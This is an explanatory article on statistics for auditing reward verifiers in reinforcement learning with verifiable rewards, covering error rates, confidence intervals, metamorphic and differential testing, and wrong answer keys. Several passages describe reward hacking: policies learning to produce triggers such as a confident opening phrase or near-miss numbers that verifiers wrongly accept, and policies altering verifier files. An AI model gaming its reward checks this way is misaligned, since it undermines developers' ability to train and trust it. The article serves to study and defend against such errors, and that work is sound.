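# Uncertainty metrics for reward verifiers

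## What a reward verifier is and how its verdicts go wrong

A reward verifier is an automatic check that decides whether a language model's response to a training problem counts as correct. Only responses that pass earn a reward, and training makes responses like them more common. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. An older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its rewards from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. RLVR instead uses a mechanical test, such as whether the final number matches the answer key or whether a program passes its tests.

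*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The method is attractive partly because its reward takes little compute and needs no human annotators. The verifier is software, sometimes with another language model inside, and it has to parse the output, extract the answer, compare values or run tests, and stop anything that runs too long. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) points out that a bug in any of these steps becomes something that training can reward. This is a reason to doubt another part of the method's appeal, which is that many people have assumed a model cannot easily game the reward.

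### From verdict to update

Call the model in training the policy. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of training into four steps. First the policy receives a prompt x, say a maths problem, and samples G separate responses to it, y_1 to y_G. Each of these is a rollout. Next the verifier checks every rollout and returns a reward r_i, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Then the training algorithm compares the rollouts with one another. A common choice of algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each rollout a score called its advantage:

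A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Earlier algorithms trained a second network, the value network, to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO drops that network and lets the group serve as the yardstick, a saving that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives as the reason for the design. The fourth step changes the policy's parameters θ:

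Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ A_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x)

The gradient term gives the direction to move the parameters to make y_i more likely, and η sets the step size. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Practical versions also limit how far the policy can move in one update, but the logic is the same.

Suppose the policy samples eight rollouts, two of them correct, and the verifier gets every verdict right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one of the wrong rollouts, all three accepted rollouts get about +1.29. The update then reinforces the wrong response as strongly as each correct one, and reinforces each correct one less than before. If the verifier instead rejects one of the two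 correct rollouts, that rollout gets about −0.38, and training makes a correct response less likely. When all eight verdicts are the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

### Kinds of verifier

Answer checkers extract the final answer from a response, convert it to a standard form and compare it with a reference answer, using string rules, numeric tolerances or symbolic algebra. They commonly fail to recognise that two answers are equivalent. A checker that compares strings may reject "1/2" because the reference answer is "0.5". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a checker cannot match by comparing numbers alone. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) shows that a widely used checker accepts \frac{1}{2}, the LaTeX typesetting code for one half, but rejects it when a full stop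 follows.

Execution-based checks run the response, usually as a program against unit tests, each of which supplies an input and compares the output with the expected one. Running a formal proof through a proof checker such as Lean also counts. The typical weakness is that the tests cover too little. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should return the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorts the elements and then converts them to a set, which does not preserve order. The expected results in the original tests were lists like [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], which happen to come back from a set in ascending order, so the function passed every test even though it fails on an input containing 6, 8 and 1.

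A judge is a verifier that is itself a language model. It reads the response, usually alongside a reference answer, and issues a verdict, so it can recognise that 180 minutes equals 3 hours without a rule written for that case. This flexibility also lets a judge mistake a surface pattern for a sign of correctness, such as an opening phrase that sounds like careful reasoning. Gupta and Joshi mention judges approving a response that consisted only of a colon.

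Some training set-ups combine these kinds of verifier. Huang and colleagues run an answer checker first and use a judge only on the responses the checker rejects. The judge can then accept correct answers that the checker rejected for their unusual format. However, the checker's wrong acceptances remain, and any wrong acceptances by the judge add to them.

Gupta and Joshi list three ways a verdict can go wrong outside the checking step: the reference answer may be mistaken or incomplete, the extraction step may pick up the wrong part of the response, and in some environments the policy can alter the verifier or the files it relies on.

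### Verdicts against the truth

A verifier can accept or reject a response that is either correct or incorrect, so there are four possible outcomes. This table shows them with invented counts for a batch of 1,000 responses, 400 of which are correct.

| | Correct response | Incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | true positive (360) | false positive (60) |
| Verifier rejects | false negative (40) | true negative (540) |

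The false-positive rate, ρ+, is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, here 60 out of 600, or 10%. The false-negative rate, ρ−, is the share of correct responses that it rejects, here 40 out of 400, also 10%. Neither rate is calculated over all 1,000 responses. If a test batch contains no correct responses, ρ− is undefined, and Ray reports it as "N/A" because a zero would look like a perfect score.

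A third quantity, the false discovery rate, starts from the accepted responses and gives the share of them that are incorrect. Here it is 60 out of 420, about 14%. It is easy to confuse with ρ+, and the difference matters a good deal when the policy is weak. Keep both error rates at 10% but let only 50 of the 1,000 responses be correct. The verifier now accepts 45 correct responses and 95 incorrect ones, so 68% of the rewards go to wrong answers. The verifier has not changed at all. (Many studies report precision and recall instead, which are one minus the false discovery rate and one minus ρ−.)

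Youden's J, which Rad and colleagues take from a 1950 paper by Youden, combines the two error rates:

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

J equals the gap between the acceptance rates of correct and incorrect responses, in the example 90% minus 10%, or 0.8. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, a wrong response is as likely to pass as a right one, so the verdict carries no information, and below zero, wrong responses pass more often than right ones. Let r* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. If errors depend only on r*, the average reward for a response is ρ+ + J·r*. In GRPO, every rollout in the group receives the ρ+ part, so subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves a correctness signal scaled by J. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales the signal again. This is why Rad and colleagues could build a theory of training with noisy verdicts around J. However, J does not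 distinguish false acceptances from false rejections, so a verifier with ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0 has the same J as one with the two rates swapped.

The table also assumes that the verifier returns a verdict, but it may crash or time out. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs that get any verdict, separately from the error rates. Otherwise a verifier that crashes on every wrong answer would appear to have rejected them all.

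### Who decides what "correct" means

All of these rates require a true label for each response, and someone has to choose what that label represents. Gupta and Joshi define it as the reward the designer intends, which is usually based on whether the final answer is correct. By that standard, a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a true positive. If the designer wanted valid reasoning, the same response is a false positive, and ρ+ rises even though the verifier and policy haven't changed.

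Formats raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Ray's strict checker fails a response that mentions the right number in its prose but never marks a final answer, though another designer could reasonably pass it. Xin writes a contract for each verifier, listing the kinds of input it is meant to handle, and counts a rejection as an error only when the input falls within the contract. Xin admits that writing the contracts took judgement, and the published code includes them so that others can object. Lean has a version of the problem too, because it certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

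An error rate is hard to interpret without a stated definition of correctness, because two audits of the same verifier can produce different rates under different definitions without either being wrong.

### What "uncertainty" can mean

People use "uncertainty" to mean at least three different things when they talk about verifiers, and a measure of one can be useless as a measure of another.

One kind of uncertainty is statistical uncertainty about an error rate. If a verifier accepts 10 of 100 incorrect responses, the estimate of ρ+ is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 5.5% to 17.4% (by Wilson's method, which Xin uses). If it accepts 1,000 of 10,000, the interval narrows to between 9.4% and 10.6%. More labels make the estimate more precise but don't lower the error rate itself.

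A verifier is unstable if it can give different verdicts on the same response. A judge that samples its output may accept a response on one run and reject it on another, and the flip rate measures how often this happens. Ordinary answer checkers are deterministic, so their flip rate is zero.

The disagreement rate between two verifiers is the share of responses on which their verdicts differ. If both are supposed to apply the same standard of correctness, a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Agreement doesn't show that both are right, because two verifiers that share a faulty answer key will agree on its mistakes. Ray distinguishes disagreement from error because a stricter verifier, used as a practical stand-in for the truth, can also be wrong.

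A checker can be consistently wrong. One answer checker in Xin's audit accepts any number within a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000. If the reference is 10,000 and the response is 10,001, the difference is exactly one part in 10,000, so the checker accepts the response every time. If a training set contains only exact arithmetic problems with answers of 10,000 or more, and a policy's mistakes are all off by one, the checker accepts every mistake. The flip rate is then zero and ρ+ is 100%. A second checker with the same tolerance would never disagree with the first, and a large audit would put a very narrow interval around 100%.

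A judge with an independent 10% chance of getting each verdict wrong has a J of 0.8. On those arithmetic problems it is by far the better verifier, even though two of its judgements of the same response will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) and the other verifier's flip rate is zero.

### Random and systematic errors

That judge makes a particularly simple kind of error, called random error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines this as error that depends on whether the response is correct but not on anything else about the prompt or response. It is usually modeled by reversing the true verdict with some fixed probability. Systematic error does depend on other properties of the prompt or response. The paper's examples are verifiers that accept wrong answers close to the true one and verifiers that accept wrong answers containing a particular keyword.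 The property that sets off the error is called its trigger.

Unit tests provide the clearest natural example of systematic error. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time the policy writes it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes this as a standing reward for that program on that task. A deterministic verifier can hardly make any other kind of error, because the prompt and response fully determine its verdict. But a judge whose verdicts vary between runs can also err systematically. If it accepts wrong answers 5% of the time in general but 60% of the time when they open with a confident phrase, the policy still earns more reward on average by opening wrong answers with that phrase.

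The distinction matters because training can teach the policy to use a trigger. Suppose all eight rollouts on a hard prompt are wrong and the verifier accepts one of them. The accepted rollout has an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven have −0.38 each. If the acceptance was random, the next wrong response it accepts will have nothing in particular in common with this one, and over many prompts the updates towards particular wrong responses tend to average out. If the verifier accepted the rollout because it began with "Thought process:", the next wrong response it accepts will probably begin the same way, and the updates will add up. Repeated reward feedback is enough to cause this, as Ray notes. The policy doesn't need to see the verifier's code or intend any deception.

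When false negatives are systematic, the policy can instead learn to avoid their trigger. If a checker rejects answers followed by a full stop, for example, the policy learns to leave off the full stop, which does little harm. Egashira and colleagues point out that ρ+ and ρ− stay constant throughout training under random error, but can rise or fall under systematic error as the policy learns to produce or avoid the trigger. An error rate measured before training may therefore become inaccurate as the policy changes.

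An exploitable error is a systematic false positive whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Some systematic false positives are not exploitable because their triggers never appear in a rollout, and GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples. Other triggers depend partly on the prompt, which the policy does not choose. With the tolerance bug, for example, the policy can produce a near miss but cannot control whether the reference is above 10,000. How often a trigger must appear is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the policy as much as on the verifier. A model that already opens half its answers with the triggering phrase will be rewarded for it from the first step, while one that never writes the phrase may train against the same judge for a long time without triggering the bug.

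## Measuring error rates against known answers

The most direct way to find out how often a verifier is wrong is to run it on responses whose correctness someone has already established, and count the mistakes. Write TP, FP, FN and TN for the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. The estimates are:

estimated ρ+ = FP / (FP + TN)

estimated ρ− = FN / (FN + TP)

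Because the denominators differ, even a large audit can estimate one of the rates imprecisely. If a policy is right 5% of the time and an auditor labels 1,000 of its responses, about 950 of them help to estimate ρ+ and only about 50 help to estimate ρ−. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) works through a similar case, in which a classifier detects 88% of the texts it should. With 300 such texts in the sample, the 95% interval runs from 83.8% to 91.2%. With 30, it runs from 71.9% to 95.5%, and adding texts that the classifier should not detect does not narrow it.

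An auditor can fix the imbalance by picking responses according to their labels. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) estimates both rates from a small balanced calibration set. This works because doubling the number of correct responses doesn't change the share of them that the verifier rejects. It does change the share of accepted responses that are wrong, so a balanced set doesn't directly give the false discovery rate. An auditor who picks responses by verdict and labels only the rejected ones learns what share of rejections were mistakes, which isn't ρ−.

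### Intervals and the rule of three

The textbook 95% interval for a proportion is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed error rate and n is the number of cases. It works badly for good verifiers, whose error rates are near zero. If a verifier rejects all 20 incorrect responses in an audit, the formula gives ρ+ = 0% with an interval of zero width, even though 20 cases can't rule out a nonzero error rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluation datasets with known true rates. At n = 100, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

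Wilson's interval behaves much better:

[n·p̂ + z²/2 ± z·√(n·p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²), with z = 1.96 for 95%

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is roughly the error rate the auditor would have found with four more responses, two of them errors. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods on synthetic and real evaluation data and also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes.

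When an audit finds no errors, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/n on the error rate, where n is the number of independent cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this rule to a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5. They inspected 100 of its decisions, added the error patterns they found to its prompt, and then drew a fresh sample. The fresh sample is essential because a prompt revised to fix 100 particular cases will do well on those cases. The final 100 decisions contained no errors, which bounds the error rate at 3%. (Wilson's upper limit for the same result is 3.7%, a little higher because the interval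 is two-sided.) By the rule of three, showing that ρ+ is below 1% takes about 300 incorrect responses with no acceptances, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

All of these formulas assume independent cases, but rollouts for the same prompt are not independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Xin estimated the correlation between verifier errors within a group at 0.53, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means the verifier errs on either all of a group's rollouts or none. With a standard correction from survey sampling, each group of eight has an effective sample size of 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7. An audit of 100 prompts with eight rollouts each would then be about as precise as one with 170 independent responses, not 800, and the correct interval would be roughly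 twice as wide as the one Wilson's formula gives. The figure may not carry over to other audits, because Xin computed it from rule-based verdicts without human labels of correctness, and part of the clustering may reflect how hard each prompt is. Still, ignoring clustering can make intervals much too narrow. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing games, intervals that allowed for repeated trials were typically about four times as wide as Wilson's.

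The usual remedy is to bootstrap over prompts. The auditor draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original audit, keeps every response to each drawn prompt, and recomputes the error rate. After a thousand or more repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form the 95% interval. The same procedure gives intervals for the false discovery rate on a representative sample and for J, which combines two proportions and has no Wilson formula of its own.

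However, the bootstrap can only resample errors that the audit found. If the audit found no false positives, the interval again collapses to zero. To address this, Anglin adds one or two invented observations to each cell of the four-outcome table before resampling.

### From error rates to wrong rewards

The false discovery rate rises as the policy gets weaker, and a formula shows by how much. Let a be the policy's accuracy, the share of its responses that are correct. A share 1 − a of responses is incorrect, and the verifier accepts ρ+ of these, so ρ+(1 − a) of all responses are both incorrect and accepted. By the same reasoning, (1 − ρ−)a of all responses are both correct and accepted. Dividing the wrong acceptances by all acceptances gives:

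false discovery rate = ρ+(1 − a) / [ρ+(1 − a) + (1 − ρ−)a]

Take a verifier with ρ+ = 0.05 and ρ− = 0.10.

| Policy accuracy a | Accepted and incorrect | Accepted and correct | Share of rewards that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.720 | 1.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.450 | 5.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.180 | 18% |
| 0.02 | 0.049 | 0.018 | 73% |

Wrong rewards outnumber right ones once accuracy falls below about 5.3%. At such low accuracy, ρ+ affects the false discovery rate far more than ρ− does. With a = 0.02, raising ρ− from 0.10 to 0.30 increases the rate only from 73% to 78%, while halving ρ+ instead lowers it to 58%.

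Uncertainty about ρ+ creates uncertainty about the share of rewards that go to incorrect responses. If the 5% estimate came from 5 acceptances among 100 incorrect responses, the 95% Wilson interval for ρ+ is 2.2% to 11.2%. Across that interval, the share of rewards that go to incorrect responses at a = 0.20 ranges from 9% to 33%, even if ρ− is known exactly.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which prompts receive the wrong rewards. A policy with a = 0.50 might always solve half of its prompts and never solve the other half. The table's 5.3% would still be right for the whole batch, but every reward on the prompts the policy can't solve would be wrong. Since GRPO compares rollouts only within a prompt, it would never compare those wrongly rewarded rollouts with correct ones.

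### Testing checkers with rewritten answers

Labelling is the slow part of an audit, and Xin's September 2026 audit of answer checkers avoids it with metamorphic testing, a technique from software testing. Xin rewrites a reference answer in a way that can't change its value, for instance by adding a line break at the end, then gives the checker the original as the reference and the rewrite as the response. Any rejection is a false negative, so nobody has to adjudicate it. If the rewrite instead changes the value, say by adding one, any acceptance is a false positive.

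The audit used 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from maths datasets, and Xin created the other 2,000 because sets and intervals were too rare in the real data to test properly. Applying 43 rewriting rules in 14 categories to these answers produced 307,420 verdicts from four verifier configurations. Two configurations used Hugging Face's Math-Verify library, one with the default setting, which reads LaTeX, and the other with a setting that reads only plain expressions. The third, a string normaliser descended from DeepSeek's maths work, tidies both answers and compares the text. The fourth, a cascade, tries an exact text match, then a numeric comparison with a tolerance, then symbolic algebra.

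The table gives the results for rewrites that preserve meaning and fall within each checker's contract.

| Configuration | Rewrites tested | Accepted | Coverage | Accepted, of those judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

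A perfect checker would accept everything. Xin says the spread from 53.8% to 95.2% arises on identical inputs, but the number of rewrites varies with the contracts, so some of the spread comes from differences in the tests. The top ranking also changes on real reference answers alone, where the string normaliser drops to 87.8%, slightly below the cascade at 88.3%. The two Math-Verify settings still differ widely, at 84.1% and 57.5%.

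Whitespace and punctuation, such as a final full stop or line break, were the main cause of rejection. They accounted for 93.0% of failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting and 74.1% in its plain setting. These failures are much easier to fix than failures to parse difficult notation.

But the 93.0% depends heavily on the mix of tests. Whitespace and punctuation rewrites made up half of the LaTeX setting's tests, 15,704 of 31,266. The setting rejected 37.2% of these and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but the sets contributed few failures because there were only 634 of them. If a policy's problems often had sets as answers, the pattern of errors would be quite different.

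Xin also compared the verdicts of the two Math-Verify settings, which disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 rewrites. Every rewrite was correct, so in each disagreement exactly one setting rejected a correct answer. The rewrites include forms that the plain setting was never meant to read, so the disagreement rate is a poor measure of how buggy the library is. It is better evidence that naming only "Math-Verify" in a training report doesn't specify the reward.

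The false positives were concentrated in the cascade's verdicts on large numbers. Xin gave each checker answers that were off by one, and three of the four configurations rejected all of them. The cascade rejected every one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards, because of the relative tolerance described earlier. Its overall false positive rate on these tests was 16.0% (Wilson interval 14.1% to 18.1%), which is the share of test cases, 206 out of 1,287, with a reference answer of at least 10,000. That share might be close to zero in a training set of primary-school arithmetic and close to 100% in a set of problems about populations. The interval correctly describes sampling error for this mix of answers, but it doesn't estimate the error rate on either of those training sets.

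### Crashes and coverage

In the table, the cascade never rejects a correct answer when it returns a verdict. All of its failures are crashes, parsing errors or timeouts. Xin ran each check in a separate process with a five-second limit and recorded missing verdicts as a separate outcome, which lowers coverage.

Separating crashes from rejections matters most for false positives. Suppose a checker receives 100 incorrect answers, accepts 4, rejects 36 and crashes on 60. Counting the crashes as rejections gives ρ+ = 4%, but the rate among the 40 answers it judged is 10%. Training code may give a crash a reward of zero, in which case the 4% describes that run, because zero is the right reward for a wrong answer. However, the crashes provide no evidence about whether the checker can tell a wrong answer from a right one. If someone later fixes the parser, the other 60 answers will reach the comparison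 step for the first time, and some may pass. The fix would then seem to have created false positives that the crashes had been hiding.

If a verifier crashes on a correct answer and the answer earns no reward, the effect is the same as a false negative. An audit therefore needs to report error rates over all inputs as well as over those the verifier judged.

Coverage also complicates comparisons of accuracy. In Xin's study of rollouts, human annotators labelled 5,556 responses. A checker that requires an exact text match gave the right verdict on 75.9% of them. A numeric checker scored 98.2%, but only on the 30.9% of responses it could handle, mostly plain numbers. Neither figure shows which would make the better reward, because the two checkers faced different questions. (The annotators agreed on all 200 responses that both of them labelled, which Xin flags as suspiciously perfect for a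 task with borderline cases.)

### Rates on real model outputs

Rewritten answers show which forms a checker mishandles, but measuring how often those forms come up requires labelled responses that a model wrote. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers this way, using responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then a strong open reasoning model. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing its answer with the reference. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.93.

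The study reports recall, which is 1 − ρ−. Converted to false-negative rates, the results on four maths datasets and one general-science dataset are:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The checkers did worst on the dataset with the most varied answers. They also rejected correct responses more often when the responses came from stronger models. These models solve harder problems, whose answers can take more forms. One rejected response gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4.

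Precision was at least 0.98 throughout, but high precision on a strong model's outputs doesn't guarantee a low ρ+. Precision is one minus the false discovery rate, so it depends on how accurate the policy was. For Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1, the published precision was 0.988 and recall was 0.877, and a random-guessing baseline suggests that about 18% of the rejected responses were correct. Together, these figures give rough estimates of 64% for policy accuracy and 1.9% for ρ+. If both error rates stayed the same for a policy that was right 2% of the time, about half of its rewards would go to wrong answers.

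This estimate is based on at most about fifteen false positives, and GPT-4o's labelling errors could account for several of them. When measured error rates are around 1%, the quality of the labels matters as much as how many there are.

Huang and colleagues also tested having a judge review the checker's rejections. On Skywork-OR1, adding a small model trained for verification raised recall from 0.877 to 0.976 and lowered precision only from 0.988 to 0.980, although some such judges were exploited during training despite scoring well on fixed data. A judge working alone can do much worse. For the benchmark MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker had ρ− = 10.4% and no false positives, while a language-model verifier had ρ− = 16.2% and ρ+ = 33.6%. J is therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge.

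In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled four responses from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for each of more than 250,000 maths problems. They asked two language models to re-examine the 226,000 responses that contained a marked final answer but failed a rule-based checker. The two models agreed that 87,000 of these (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. They counted a response as incorrect when the models disagreed, so the true number of correct responses could be higher.

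The paper's abstract presents this as over 38% of model-generated responses suffering from false negatives. In fact it is the share of *rejected* responses that were correct, which follows a different formula from ρ−:

share of rejections that are mistaken = ρ−a / [ρ−a + (1 − ρ+)(1 − a)]

The value rises with the policy's accuracy, because an accurate policy produces few wrong answers for the verifier to reject. There were about a million responses in all. If the checker correctly accepted nearly all of the other 774,000, ρ− was about 87,000 / 861,000, or 10%. It would be somewhat higher if many of those 774,000 had failed for lack of a marked answer. So the checker's false-negative rate was probably closer to the rates Huang and colleagues found on maths than to 38%.

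### Constructed and sampled test cases

The rates from Xin's audit and from Huang and colleagues measure different things, even for the same library. Rewriting rules determine how often each form appears in a constructed test, while in a sampled test the policy does. If a share w_k of a policy's correct responses takes form k, and the checker rejects a share f_k of that form, then:

ρ− = Σ w_k f_k

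A constructed audit estimates the rejection rates f_k well, even for rare forms that a modest sample of rollouts might miss, but it can't estimate w_k, the share of a policy's correct answers that take each form. Xin's figures for the LaTeX setting of Math-Verify give a 37.2% rejection rate for whitespace and punctuation rewrites and about 2.8% for everything else. Half of the tests are in the first group, so the overall rate is 20%. If only 5% of a policy's correct answers were in that group, the overall rate would be 4.5%.

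Xin suggests that the constructed rate is a lower bound on the rate for real outputs, because models also produce equivalences that no rewriting rule covers. But Huang and colleagues report 5% to 12% for Math-Verify on maths, which is below the constructed 20%, so the bound doesn't hold in general. Rewriting rules can miss difficult equivalences while exaggerating easy ones.

Disagreement between checkers also depends on which answers they check. In Xin's rollout study, the average reward was 0.247 under exact text matching and 0.263 under the most lenient of four rule-based configurations. That gap is small compared with the 49.9% disagreement on rewrites in the audit. The audit used different configurations, so the comparison is imperfect, but the checkers evidently agreed on most of the rollouts.

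Constructed wrong answers may be easier to reject than a model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues tested a maths reward model (a model that scores responses, here with a cut-off for acceptance) on a calibration set whose incorrect responses were artificially corrupted. The model accepted only 2.0% of the incorrect responses and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. The 2.0% may not apply to a policy's wrong answers, which usually come with plausible working. Fuzzing a pair of verifiers, which generates test inputs automatically, has the same limitation, because the inputs a verifier misjudges may not be ones the policy would produce. Sampling from the policy solves this only for the policy at the time of the audit, since its outputs change during training.

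### When the answer key is wrong

The analysis so far assumes that the reference answers are correct. Suppose instead that a share k of them is wrong and the checker compares answers perfectly. The checker then rejects every correct response to the prompts with wrong references, so ρ− equals k if the policy is equally accurate on all prompts. The effect on ρ+ depends on how often the policy's wrong answers match the wrong reference. This will almost never happen if the reference contains a typo, but it could happen often if another language model wrote the reference, because models tend to make similar mistakes. A reference that lists only one of several valid answers raises ρ− but doesn't change ρ+.

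Audits that use the answer key as their standard can't detect errors in the key. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judged whether a response matched the reference, so a response that reproduced a wrong reference would count as correct. Xin's rewrites can't reveal these errors either. But a rewrite equals its original whether or not the original solves the problem, so the audit isolates errors in the comparison step.

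People who have checked answer keys have found many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgements on steps in mathematical reasoning. Zhu and Kang examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. One author proposed a correction and a second checked it, and they repeated this until the check passed. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples, or 62%. If ρ− were anywhere near 62%, improving the comparison step would hardly help.

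Zhu and Kang also found correct answers in a maths dataset that earlier researchers had built to contain only wrong ones. Of 20 examples chosen at random, 8 were correct. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, used Math-Verify to compare these with the dataset's answers, and passed the remainder to the GPT-5 judge described above. This removed 16.4% of the dataset. GPT-5 Pro had identified an incomplete reference in 9.0% of the dataset, and failures to recognise equivalent answers accounted for the rest of the removals.

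The two figures are hard to reconcile. The Wilson interval for 8 out of 20 runs from 22% to 61%, and a true rate of 16.4% would produce eight or more correct answers in a sample of 20 only about 1% of the time. Either the small sample was unrepresentative by chance or the filtering missed some correct answers, and Zhu and Kang describe their figure as a minimum. For their purpose, it did little harm if GPT-5 Pro wrongly treated an answer as valid, because a match with that answer only removed an example that could have stayed. In an audit of a verifier, the same mistake would make a correct rejection look like a false negative.

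## Comparing a verifier with a stricter one

Running a second verifier on responses is quicker than labelling them. If two verifiers are meant to apply the same standard, the responses they disagree on are a good place to look for errors. Software engineers call this differential testing. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A generator wrote random programs and several compilers processed each one. Any difference in the results was a possible bug, so nobody had to work out in advance what each program should do.

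McKeeman also describes two difficulties that apply to verifiers. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two compilers can differ without either being wrong. Developers also often dismissed the bugs that random programs exposed, saying "Nobody would do that." The matching objection for a verifier is that no policy would ever write the response that exposes the bug.

### Disagreements and exploit candidates

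Usually one verifier is the one a training run would use, and the other is a stricter or stronger reference verifier. Both verifiers judge each response, giving a pair of verdicts.

| | Reference accepts | Reference rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier under test accepts | agreement | exploit candidate |
| Verifier under test rejects | possible false negative | agreement |

The disagreement rate is the share of all responses on which the two verdicts differ. The exploit-candidate rate is the share of all responses that the verifier under test accepts and the reference rejects. In contrast, ρ+ is a share of only the incorrect responses.

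The direction matters a lot: the two Math-Verify settings in Xin's audit disagreed on about half of the rewrites without a single false positive.

Even an exploit candidate need not be a false positive. It is either an incorrect response that the verifier under test wrongly accepts or a correct response that the reference wrongly rejects. If a is the share of responses that are correct, then:

exploit-candidate rate ≤ ρ+(1 − a) + ρ−(reference) · a

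Here ρ+ belongs to the verifier under test. Only when the reference has no false negatives is every exploit candidate a real false positive.

### What a disagreement rate proves

Let e₁ and e₂ be the overall error rates of the two verifiers, meaning the share of all responses on which each gives the wrong verdict, and let b be the share on which both are wrong. There are only two possible verdicts, so the verifiers differ exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The first verifier alone is wrong on a share e₁ − b of responses, and the second alone on e₂ − b. Adding these gives:

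disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2b ≤ e₁ + e₂

A disagreement rate of 10% therefore means that the two error rates add up to at least 10%, so at least one verifier is wrong on 5% of responses or more. But it puts no upper limit on either error rate, because b could be large. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, give the special case of two models with the same error rate, whose disagreement rate can be anywhere from zero to twice that error rate.

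*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared candidate judges with the majority vote of a stronger panel, and the best judge agreed with the panel 92% of the time. If the panel were always right, that judge's error rate would be 8%. If the judge and the panel were both wrong on 10% of verdicts, agreement would still be 92%, but the judge's error rate would be between 10% and 18%.

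Shared mistakes are common even among programs written by different people. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) discusses an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which wrote 48 versions in three programming languages. Out of a million test inputs, 429 caused two or more versions to fail, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Two verifiers written from the same vague idea of a correct answer would face the same problem.

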